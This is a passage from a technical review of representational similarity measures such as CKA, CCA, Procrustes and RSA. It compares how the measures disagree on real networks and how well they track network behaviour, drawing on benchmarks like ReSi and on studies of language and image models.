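The same work offers a way to interpret several of these measures in terms of what one could extract from a layer. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's features, $Xw$, that approximates some target list $z$ with one number for each input. The weights are the solution of

$$\max_w\ \tfrac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top G\, w, \qquad G = \tfrac{a}{n} X^\top X + b I .$$

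The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalises large outputs and large weights, with strengths set by $a$ and $b$ respectively. To compare two networks, we find the best readout of the same target from each and take the inner product of the two outputs. We then average this over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and normalise the result to lie between 0 and 1.

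This average is exactly linear CKA when $a = 0$, which penalises only large weights. It is the mean squared canonical correlation when the widths are equal and $b = 0$, which penalises only large outputs.

In the ten-direction example, the score depends on how heavily large weights are penalized. A readout can reproduce large directions with small weights, but it needs large weights to reproduce small directions. Under a heavy penalty, any part of the target along the shared direction therefore comes out 100 times as strongly as an equal part along one of the others, so the two networks' outputs are nearly identical for almost every target. With no penalty, all ten directions come through equally, and on average only a tenth of the output agrees. With $a = 1$, the score rises from 0.10 at $nb = 0$ to 0.30 at $nb = 1$ and 0.92 at $nb = 10$, and approaches 0.999 as the penalty grows further.

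CCA and CKA are the same quantity under different assumptions about what makes information hard to extract. This settles part of the dispute between them, because a researcher who knows how later layers or a trained classifier will use the activations has a reason to prefer one. This relationship also explains why a measure based on the activations' shape can be relevant to how they are used, at least when that use is linear.

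The choice of targets remains open. The average is over lists of random numbers that are unrelated from one input to the next, and few real tasks have targets like that. The average can also hide complete disagreement. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* also gives formulas for the best and worst cases, and in the ten-direction example the worst-case agreement is zero. For a target along one of $X$'s small directions, the readout from $X$ reproduces the target's pattern exactly, while the readout from $Y$ is zero for every input, under either penalty. If the task is known in advance, one can put its target into the formula instead of averaging. The derivation covers only regression targets, and extending it to linear classifiers is still an open problem.

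## How much do the measures disagree on real networks?

On trained networks, the measures can agree almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending largely on how different the networks are. Most measures give similar rankings when a comparison mixes trained and untrained networks, but their rankings diverge far more among language models of the same size.

### Matching layers between copies of a network

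In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues showed the disagreement with a test that has a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, starting each copy from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the layer of another copy with the highest similarity score. A measure succeeds if that layer is at the same depth. Without the output layer there are nine candidates, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

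Linear CKA identified the right layer in 99.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA, 9.9% for SVCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA. Mean CCA's result is far below chance, which suggests that it systematically scored the wrong layers as more similar. Averaging the squared correlations instead raised CCA to 10.6% and SVCCA to 15.1%, still close to chance. Without its denominator, CKA identified the right layer in only 22.2% of cases.

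The ranking of measures did not carry over to transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten copies of a translation model, using 75,804 tokens as rows. The model's encoder has twelve sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. They recorded representations at several points within each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of layers each measure matched correctly, including CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which emphasises nearby points. The kernel's bandwidth, a fraction of the median distance between inputs, sets how near those points must be.

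| Measure | Image classifier | Transformer, after feature rescaling | Transformer, after attention or feed-forward step | Transformer, after addition to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean of squares | 10.6 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
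| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

Every measure does far better than chance on the transformers, but their ranking depends on where in the sublayer the activations are recorded. Linear CKA beats CCA after the rescaling step, but it has the lowest score in the table after the addition to the residual stream, where researchers often record activations from language models. CCA may have recovered because all the transformer's layers are equally wide, or because the tokens far outnumber the features. Kornblith and colleagues did not vary these two factors separately.

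The test assumes that corresponding layers ought to be the most similar ones, which is reasonable for copies of one network. But it only asks a measure to put the layers of two such copies in order. A researcher comparing Llama with Falcon needs a measure that can put pairs of different models in order, and no architecture diagram gives the right answer there. (ReSi extends the idea of a known answer to other kinds of difference between networks.)

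### Eleven language models under four measures

Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues were among the first to make this kind of comparison on language models with about seven billion parameters. They used 11 freely available models that had not been tuned to follow instructions, including Llama, Falcon, GPT-J, OPT and StableLM Alpha. They took prompts from Winogrande, a benchmark in which a model chooses which of two people or things fills a blank in a sentence, and HumanEval, in which it writes a short program to fit a description. For each prompt, they recorded the final token's vector in the last layer before the output classifier.

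Their main comparison used four measures, all of which ignore rotation and overall scaling, so a difference in those invariances can't explain any disagreement:

- Procrustes, computed after bringing both activation matrices to the same overall size.
- Aligned cosine similarity, which uses the same best rotation, then averages the cosine between each prompt's two vectors.
- Norm RSM-difference, which tabulates the cosine similarity of every pair of prompts in each model and takes the size of the difference between the two tables.
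- Neighbour overlap in its Jaccard form, with cosine similarity deciding which prompts are neighbours.

Eleven models form 55 pairs, and each measure ranks these pairs from most to least similar. On Winogrande, the Spearman correlation between two measures' rankings averaged 0.35. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two measures put any two model pairs in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated measures. On HumanEval, where the researchers added two models trained specially on code, the average correlation was 0.65, or about 73% agreement.

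The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of measure. The rankings on Winogrande and HumanEval had an average correlation of only 0.34. GPT-J, for example, had Procrustes scores in line with the other models' on Winogrande but stood out as dissimilar on HumanEval. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues had expected some change because the models saw different amounts of code in training. But the disagreement between measures also depended on the dataset. Procrustes and Norm RSM-difference gave different patterns on Winogrande and very similar ones on HumanEval, so a researcher can't assume that measures that agree on one dataset will agree on another.

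On Winogrande, the measures disagreed about which models were outliers. Falcon stood out from the other models under Procrustes and Jaccard similarity. Under aligned cosine similarity and Norm RSM-difference, it stood out much less, and GPT-J and OPT looked like the outliers instead.

The formulas narrow down the possible causes. Once both matrices have unit size, the squared Procrustes distance is

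$$d^2 = 2 - 2\sum_i \|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|\cos\theta_i ,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two models' vectors for prompt $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them after the rotation. Aligned cosine similarity is the plain average of the same cosines. If all prompts had vectors of equal length, the two measures would therefore rank every pair of models identically. When they single out different models, the reason must be that some prompts have longer vectors than others, which affects Procrustes but not the plain average.

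Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues suggest another cause. When a measure relies on cosines, a few features with a very high mean and variance may hide differences in all the others. Suppose one feature equals 10 for every prompt, and the remaining features form a vector of length 1. Two prompts whose remaining features point in opposite directions then still have a cosine of $99/101$, or 0.98. If two models each have such a feature, no entry in their cosine tables can differ by more than 0.02, and Norm RSM-difference will be small even if the models agree on nothing else. Their neighbour lists would still differ, because the constant feature doesn't change the order of the cosines.

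This could explain why Norm RSM-difference and Jaccard similarity disagree about Falcon although both use cosines, but the researchers did not test it. A constant feature also can't account for all the disagreement. In a second version of the experiment, they centred the activations, which removes any constant, and added RSA and linear CKA. The measures still gave different patterns. Centring does not remove features with a large variance, so these could still contribute to the disagreement.

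Some of the disagreement may also be noise. Both datasets contain fewer prompts than the models have features, so Procrustes and aligned cosine similarity can find a good rotation partly by chance. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues warn that these scores may be too high as a result. All 11 models date from 2023 or earlier.

Wu and Khosla found a further source of disagreement in 16 language models, from GPT-2 variants to more recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. When their weighted form of RSA counted only pairs in the smallest neighbourhoods, containing 0.5% of the sentences, the models' distances correlated at about 0.10. The correlation rose to 0.31 for neighbourhoods containing 20% of the sentences, and to 0.53 for all pairs. The models' representations are much more similar in the broad arrangement of sentences than in its details, so measures that depend on different parts of the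 arrangement can disagree. Measures can also disagree about trends. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), RSA and neighbour overlap rise with the capability of the models in a pair, while CKA does not.

### One name, several measures

Two papers that both report "CKA" may not have computed the same thing. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) uses 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in the code behind five papers. The versions differ in the kernel, the estimator and the form of the final score.

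The form of the score is the easiest difference to correct for, because anyone who knows which form a paper used can convert it to the other. Some code returns CKA itself, and some returns the angle whose cosine is CKA. As an angle, a CKA of 0.9 becomes 0.45 radians, and a perfect match becomes 0 instead of 1.

The estimator is the formula that computes the overlap of two Gram matrices from a finite sample of inputs. The usual estimator is biased upwards. For two unrelated 40 × 20 matrices of random numbers, it gives a CKA of about 0.33, while an unbiased estimator gives about 0 on average. A published biased value isn't enough to calculate the unbiased one, because the correction requires the Gram matrices.

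The choice of kernel matters on real networks too. In the layer-matching test, CKA results range from 73.6% to 98.1% on the same activations, recorded after the addition to the residual stream. The highest result and one of the lowest both come from a Gaussian kernel, with different bandwidths.

Cloos and colleagues also checked whether the versions of CKA differ only in scale, in which case scores could be converted from one version to another. They generated random datasets of 40 examples with 20 features, added increasing amounts of noise to copies of them, and scored each pair of original and copy with every version. The scores from different versions did not fall on a single curve when plotted against one another, so no general conversion exists. Each paper's code covered only a few of the versions, which makes it hard to compare results across papers.

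Conversely, one measure sometimes goes by several names. In one family of "shape metrics", for instance, setting a single parameter to 0 gives CCA and setting it to 1 gives Procrustes. Cloos and colleagues built a repository to sort out such cases, which contains about 100 measures from 14 software packages.

### Where the measures agree

The strongest evidence that the choice of measure matters less than this suggests comes from speech. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) uses vowels as a case where the right answer is known independently of any network. Phoneticians can place each vowel on a plane using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which they measure directly from a recording. The distances between vowels on this plane serve as the reference.

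The study covers 15 languages with between 5 and 28 vowel categories. For each representation, Khaous and Wisniewski averaged the vectors of all instances of a vowel, and then used RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes to compare the arrangement of the averages with the acoustic reference. They did this for 27 representations:

- eight pre-trained speech and audio models
- four neural audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound
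- four hand-designed descriptions of the sound, such as its frequency spectrum
- nine speech networks with random, untrained weights
- one image model, run at two frame rates on pictures of the sound

The three measures ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. But much of this agreement comes from the wide gap between the trained speech models and the untrained networks. When Khaous and Wisniewski left out the controls (the untrained networks and the image model), the correlations for the remaining 16 representations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. For English alone, RSA and Procrustes correlated at 0.64, about the same as the average for the language models on HumanEval.

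The untrained networks also provide a common scale for the measures, where 0% is the median score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the acoustic reference compared with itself. The table shows how far the pre-trained models score above the spectral descriptions of the sound on this anchored scale.

| Measure | Score of an untrained network | Lead in raw score | Lead on the anchored scale |
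|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.50 | 0.047 | 9.4% |
| Linear CKA | 0.67 | 0.029 | 8.7% |
| Procrustes | 0.83 | 0.012 | 6.7% |

In raw scores, the lead is four times as large under RSA as under Procrustes. On the anchored scale, the three leads are close, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. So part of the apparent disagreement between measures is only a difference in the range each one uses. In this setting, even an untrained network reaches a Procrustes score of 0.83.

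The agreement also depends on choices within each measure. Khaous and Wisniewski tested whether RSA and CKA respond differently as more vowels enter the comparison, using both Euclidean and cosine distance for RSA. Changing the distance changed the answer in four of the five configurations they tested. A clear difference between RSA and CKA appeared in two of the four and disappeared in the other two. In the configuration they examined most closely, RSA's trend changed by a factor of 2.5, while CKA's stayed exactly the same because CKA with a linear kernel has no distance setting.

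The paper's main claim is that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of measure. When two analysts each pick five English vowel categories at random, their estimates of one speech model's lead over a spectral baseline differ by 0.146 on average, although the lead is about 0.055. For the ranking of models, the claim holds only when there are few categories. Two random selections of five vowels give rankings of the 16 representations that correlate at 0.31, but selections of 14 give rankings that correlate at 0.84, which is closer agreement than RSA and Procrustes show with each other on English.

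Unlike most comparisons of language models, this setting has at most 28 rows, each an average over many sounds, and it scores networks against an external reference instead of each other. The 11 language models of Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues are all trained and similar in size, so they are more like the 16 representations that remain without the controls than the full set of 27.

The measures agree on language models when the effect is large enough. Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions that kept most of the words. Changing the logic of a sentence, such as from "nobody is riding" to "a person is riding", lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Changing who did what to whom, the syntax or the order of events hardly changed RSA. Procrustes and linear prediction showed the same pattern. Scores on all three measures were also lowest for groups of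 sentences that shared only their grammatical form.

### Combining measures into one score

If each measure captures something different, they can be combined, as Wu, Saha and colleagues did for 35 image models trained on the same dataset. They grouped the models into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels, then tested how clearly each measure separates the families. Their statistic, $d'$, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical standard deviation of the two sets of scores.

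| Measure | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs up individual features) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |
| All seven fused | 12.42 |

Measures that fit a map from one network to the other separate model families less well as the map becomes more flexible, from matching features to rotating them to applying any linear map. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also reports that stricter measures separate model families better. RSA, CKA and soft matching give similar tables of scores for the 35 models, while the two versions of CCA agree with each other much more than with the other measures.

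Wu, Saha and colleagues fused the measures using a method from genomics. They turned each measure's scores into a network of links between models, with stronger links for more similar models. They then updated the networks in rounds. In each round, they updated every network by averaging the other six and spreading that average along the network's own links between each model and its five nearest neighbours. Links that appeared under several measures grew stronger, and weak links that appeared under only one faded. After the last round, they averaged the seven networks. The fused network grouped all the self-supervised models together, regardless of architecture, whereas RSA alone gave only a rough division between convolutional networks and transformers.

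Averaging the seven tables separated the families much less well, but combining different kinds of information may not explain the whole gain. Spreading similarity along nearest-neighbour links tends to tighten clusters whatever the original measure, and comparing against a plain average does not control for that.

Family separation is also a debatable standard. *Measuring the Measures* acknowledges that it relies on human intuition about which models belong together, and that models from different families may have converged. A measure that correctly reports such a convergence would score worse on $d'$. Fusion also hides which property two models share, and Wu, Saha and colleagues still recommend looking at the individual measures to identify it.

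## Which measures track differences in what networks do?

Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so researchers have to test a measure against a substitute. One is whether it separates model families. Another is behaviour, which is easy to record. A measure should give lower scores to networks that make different predictions than to networks that make the same ones. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) use this standard in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, but concede that large networks can reach the same outputs through different internal computations. A measure can therefore be right to give two networks a low score even when their predictions match.

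### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) was the first systematic attempt to test which measures track differences in what networks do. It borrowed the ideas of sensitivity and specificity from statistics. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it doesn't respond to other changes.

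The specificity test used pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. BERT is an early transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. The version in the test has 12 layers, each 768 numbers wide. We would expect layer 7 of one model to resemble layer 7 of the other more than it resembles distant layers of its own network. PWCCA instead put the two seventh layers further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same network. Linear CKA did better, putting layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distinguished layers once they were four or five layers apart.

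To test the measures' sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal directions of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They tracked how well a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed a similarity measure's score more than a change of random seed does.

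| Measure | Directions deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that CKA misses changes in all but the top ten principal components. (For the last layer, the 97% figure leaves 23 of 768.)

The formulas for CKA and Procrustes explain their order. If a cloud has variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ and we keep only the $k$ largest directions, the scores between the full cloud and the reduced one are

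$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{Procrustes} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}} .$$

When some directions are deleted from a representation, its normalised Procrustes score against the original is the square root of the fraction of variance that remains. CKA squares the variances first, so small directions have little effect on it. In the ten-direction example, deleting all nine small directions lowers Procrustes to 0.96 but CKA only to 0.9996.

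The threshold also depends on how far apart a measure places two seeds, so this second test doesn't isolate sensitivity completely. Both tests also rely on an intuition about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues replaced it with a general procedure. They collected a set of representations, chose a functional score such as probe accuracy, and took the representation with the highest score as the reference. For each of the others, they recorded its distance from the reference and how far its score fell below the reference's, then computed the rank correlation between the two lists. The table gives the Spearman correlations for language.

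| What varies | Functional score | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted directions | Probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
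| Both seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Average | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |

The first three rows confirm the earlier tests. PWCCA is weakest when the layer varies, and CKA is weakest when small directions are removed. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because its score is always close to the best, although it comes first in only one row, where no measure does well. The three measures' averages differ by less than 0.04, while each measure's scores range over about 0.8 across the rows. How well a measure tracks behaviour therefore depends much more on the behaviour than on which of the three measures is used.

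The fourth row also complicates the idea of specificity. It covers 100 copies of the same pre-trained BERT that were trained further, or fine-tuned, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. They are about equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but on pairs with the same words and different meanings ("the judge thanked the lawyer", "the lawyer thanked the judge"), their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected part of this difference using only activations on ordinary sentences, and PWCCA detected the most. So some of the seed-to-seed variation that counted against PWCCA in the first test is a real difference in what the networks do.

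The last two rows cover 100 smaller BERT models that differ in both pre-training and fine-tuning seed, and the correlations drop almost to zero. For the test on numbers, they are not statistically significant at most layers. The correlations were similarly weak for image classifiers. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, the distance between two networks correlated at only 0.04 to 0.06 with the difference in their accuracy.

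### ReSi: six tests for 24 measures

Ding and colleagues tested five measures, three of them versions of CCA. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues extended the approach to 24 measures with ReSi, a benchmark published at ICLR in 2025. ReSi supplies sets of trained networks with a presumed order of similarity and scores each measure by how well it recovers that order.

The presumed order comes from one of two sources, which Klabunde, Wald and colleagues call groundings. In grounding by prediction, researchers assume that pairs of networks whose outputs disagree more have less similar representations. The networks in these tests differ only in their training seed, which limits other possible causes of a difference. In grounding by design, researchers train several groups of networks in different ways and assume that two networks from the same group are more alike than two from different groups.

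| Test | Grounding | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Prediction | Score pairs lower when their accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | Prediction | Score pairs lower when they disagree more on individual inputs |
| Label randomisation | Design | Separate networks trained on true labels from networks that memorised random ones |
| Shortcuts | Design | Separate networks by how far an artificial clue gave away the answer in training |
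| Augmentation | Design | Separate networks by how much the researchers distorted their training inputs |
| Layer order | Design | Score layers of one network lower the further apart they are |

The tests cover seven datasets and 14 architectures, of which seven are image classifiers, three are language models and four are graph networks, which process linked items such as papers and their citations. Of the 24 measures, two are based on CCA, eight align one representation with the other, six compare tables of similarities between inputs and three compare neighbours. Two more compare the topology of the point clouds, and the last three compare a single summary statistic of each network.

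In the language tests, the shortcut is an extra token that reveals the correct label, either always or only some of the time. The researchers drew the random labels from five new labels unrelated to the text. They augmented the text by replacing, deleting, swapping and inserting words. They then checked the accuracy of the trained networks and dropped groups that did not behave differently enough. For the shortcut test on BERT, for example, they trained five groups and kept three.

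For the two prediction tests, the score is the Spearman correlation between a measure's value and the difference in behaviour, with the sign set so that higher is better. The layer test also uses a correlation. The other three tests use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is calculated by ranking all pairs of networks from most to least similar. At each same-group pair, we take the share of pairs so far that are same-group, then average these shares. The result is 1 if all same-group pairs come first. A random ranking scores about the share of same-group pairs in the whole list.

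When Klabunde, Wald and colleagues aggregated the ranks over all tests, linear CKA came first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard neighbour overlap did best in vision, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half in every domain, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. For language models, the researchers recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure that compares tables of distances.

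Even in language, CKA leads by doing fairly well on average. The table shows six measures on one model and dataset, BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST2). The first row gives the approximate score for guessing, which is the share of pairs that come from the same group. The label and shortcut tests have three groups of five networks, so 30 of the 105 pairs are from the same group. The augmentation test has two groups of five, so 20 of the 45 pairs are.

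| Measure | Accuracy difference | Output difference | Label randomisation | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | **0.61** | 0.96 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | **0.61** | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | **1.00** |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
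| Aligned cosine | 0.02 | 0.49 | **0.99** | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | **0.17** | **0.54** | 0.35 | **0.64** | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Aligned cosine similarity separates the label groups almost perfectly but is no better than guessing on the augmentation test. Neighbour overlap is the best measure on the shortcut test but is worse than guessing on augmentation. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but fails every other test. Where its correlations are negative, it tends to rate two networks as more alike when their behaviour differs more. Procrustes is never best or worst in these tests. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, it was also never worst, and it was best only on antonyms.

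The small size of the SST2 validation set limits how much PWCCA can vary between pairs of networks. The set has 872 sentences, so the centred profiles of both networks lie in a space of 871 dimensions. Two 768-dimensional subspaces of that space must share at least $768 + 768 - 871 = 665$ dimensions. For any two full-rank representations, at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are therefore 1, and only the remaining 103 can vary.

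None of the six measures has a significant positive correlation with the difference in accuracy. This may be partly a limitation of the test, because copies that differ only in their seed tend to have similar accuracies, and one percentage point on 872 sentences is fewer than nine sentences. Five of the six measures do track output difference, a finer target that compares the two networks' predicted probabilities sentence by sentence.

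### What first place in language means

A high rank in ReSi does not mean a high score. On the shortcut test for BERT, the best of the 24 measures scored 0.64, and CKA scored 0.38, not far above the 0.29 expected from guessing. On the same test for ResNet18, an image classifier, 12 of the 24 measures, including CKA, scored a perfect 1.00. CKA can therefore rank eighth in vision with scores well above the best in language.

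Very simple statistics can also score best on a test. One of the 24 measures computes a single number for each network, the average cosine between an input's vector and the mean vector, and takes the difference between the two numbers. It scored 0.96 on the label test for BERT, compared with 0.59 for CKA, but did no better than guessing on the shortcut and augmentation tests. Memorising random labels evidently changes the overall shape of BERT's representation so much that a measure can do well on the label test without comparing the two networks input by input.

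Preprocessing also matters. ReSi includes a version of Procrustes that doesn't scale both activation matrices to the same overall size. On the label test, this version scored 0.86, while the version with scaling scored 0.49. The size of the activations therefore contains information about how BERT was trained, and normalising removes it.

The larger limitation is the choice of language models. They are BERT, ALBERT (a BERT variant whose layers share their weights) and SmolLM2-1.7B, the only one that generates text from left to right. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues fine-tuned all three as classifiers. The BERT networks start from separately pre-trained copies, because fine-tuning alone changes BERT little. The ALBERT networks all start from one pre-trained model, and the SmolLM2 networks all start from another. No test compares two models that differ in architecture, width, tokeniser or pre-training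 data. Except in the layer test, all comparisons use the last hidden layer. ReSi therefore supports using CKA to compare fine-tuned versions of the same model, but it does not establish that CKA is also the best choice for comparing Llama with Qwen.

The groupings in the design tests are also assumptions. Two networks trained with the same shortcut may not have learned to use it in the same way, and if they didn't, the test penalises a measure that correctly scores them as different. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns and that networks with identical behaviour may still differ internally. Their accuracy check shows that the groups behave differently, but it can't show that the networks within a group work alike.

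### Behaviour of image networks

Bo and colleagues compared networks with different architectures, though only in vision. They recorded the activations of 19 image networks, some of them untrained, on 20 datasets, which ranged from silhouettes and stylised photographs to faces and flowers. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the activations. They then compared the classifiers' decisions, for example by how often two classifiers failed on the same image, and correlated these behavioural similarities with the scores from eight similarity measures.

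| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Measures of behaviour agreed with one another more than the similarity measures did, with an average correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.58. This makes behaviour a fairly stable target.

The results also show that a measure that separates model families well does not necessarily track behaviour well. Soft matching, which pairs up individual features, best distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, with a $d'$ of 1.61. But the two kinds of network hardly differed in behaviour, and no behavioural measure separated them with a $d'$ above 0.61.

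The untrained networks probably raise the correlations for Procrustes and CKA. Trained and untrained networks behave very differently, and Procrustes also separates them clearly, with a $d'$ of 3.73. A single large gap can produce a high correlation even if the measure barely tracks differences among trained networks. Linear prediction scores poorly because a trained network's activations can predict those of an untrained one quite well, so this measure hardly separates the two groups. Bo and colleagues add that their results assume a particular way of reading information out of a layer, and that other measures might do better with a classifier that uses only a few neurons.

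### Large language models that give different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, come closest to the comparison that ReSi leaves out. They ran 14 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from eight families, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs, using the activations at the last token of each problem. They also checked the main result with two models of about 70 billion parameters.

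If CKA tracked behaviour, one might expect it to be highest on problems that most models solve. Usama and Chang found the reverse.

| Problems | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Solved by 10 to 14 of the models | 0.830 |
| Solved by 0 to 4 of the models | 0.897 |
| Both models in the pair give the same answer | 0.906 |
| The two models give different answers | 0.951 |
| Both models are right | 0.897 |
| Both models are wrong | 0.959 |

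Neighbour overlap shows the same pattern, rising from 0.584 on easy problems to 0.645 on hard ones. Mathematics is the exception. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, CKA fell from 0.89 on easy problems to 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they say they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also found that attention is more spread out over the text on hard problems, which could make the models' representations more alike. This evidence is correlational and covers six of the models.

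The difference between hard and easy problems is less certain than the averages make it look. Within the four subjects, the gap in favour of hard problems was 0.110, 0.084, 0.007 and −0.122, which averages only 0.02, while the pooled gap is 0.067. The hard and easy sets probably contain different mixtures of subjects, and CKA is high for any inputs that fall into a few well-separated groups, so part of the pooled gap may come from the mixture. CKA also compares only how models arrange a whole set of problems relative to one another. Two models can both separate algebra from geography in the same way and still give different answers to every problem.

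The result shows that two large language models can have a high CKA and still give different answers. In these data, the pairs of models that disagreed had a CKA of 0.95, which most readers would take as a sign that the models are nearly identical. The result doesn't prove that models process inputs more similarly when they fail.

Surprisingly, untrained models scored as more similar to one another than trained models did. Copies of the 14 models with random weights had a mean CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Neighbour overlap also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. Transformers share so much of their design that they start out similar, and training moves them apart. A CKA of 0.6 or 0.8 between two trained models is therefore no evidence by itself that they learned the same thing.

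CKA also depends on which layers are compared. Usama and Chang trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and divided each model at the first layer where the probe beat chance. Mean CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models encode a problem in similar ways but produce their answers in different ways. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, so the CKA of late layers depends heavily on how one selects them.

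They tested directly whether the information that the models share affects their answers. A probe that predicts from one model's activations whether its answer is correct was right 66% of the time when they applied it to another model, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers, so the answers depended little on what the probe found in both models.

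*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* also reports that, among small models trained under controlled conditions, those with similar representations do not always make similar predictions on an artificial language. The result depends on which representation one compares. By contrast, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) finds a modest positive link between the CKA of language models and their behaviour when they interact. The link appears on all four sets of texts used to compute CKA, and hardly changes with the kernel or with a correction for bias. On WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles, going from the lowest possible CKA to the highest corresponds to a rise of 0.13 in the behavioural score, from 0.59.

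### Compressed copies of one model

CKA does much better when the models are variants of one original. Developers often compress a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantisation), and they need to know how much this damages the model. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) compared several measures on compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It ranked the versions by their distance from the original and checked this ranking against the change in the model's loss, the error that training minimises.

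Their own measure comes from a theorem. The last step of a language model is linear: it multiplies the final activations by a matrix, the head, to get a score for each possible next token. If the activations move only a little, the loss can therefore change only a little. For an original $T$ and a variant $P$ with the same head,

$$|\text{change in loss}| \;\le\; K\sqrt{(\rho_T - \rho_P)^2 + 2\rho_T\rho_P(1-\Omega)}\; .$$

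Here $\rho$ is the typical length of an activation vector, and $\Omega$ is the cosine between the two activation matrices after each is flattened into a single vector. $\Omega$ is the normalised Procrustes score without centring or rotation, which aren't needed for variants of one model because their features still correspond. The constant $K$ is the largest distance between the head's vectors for any two tokens. The first term under the root measures a change of size, and the second measures a change of shape. If compression also alters the head, the theorem adds a third term.

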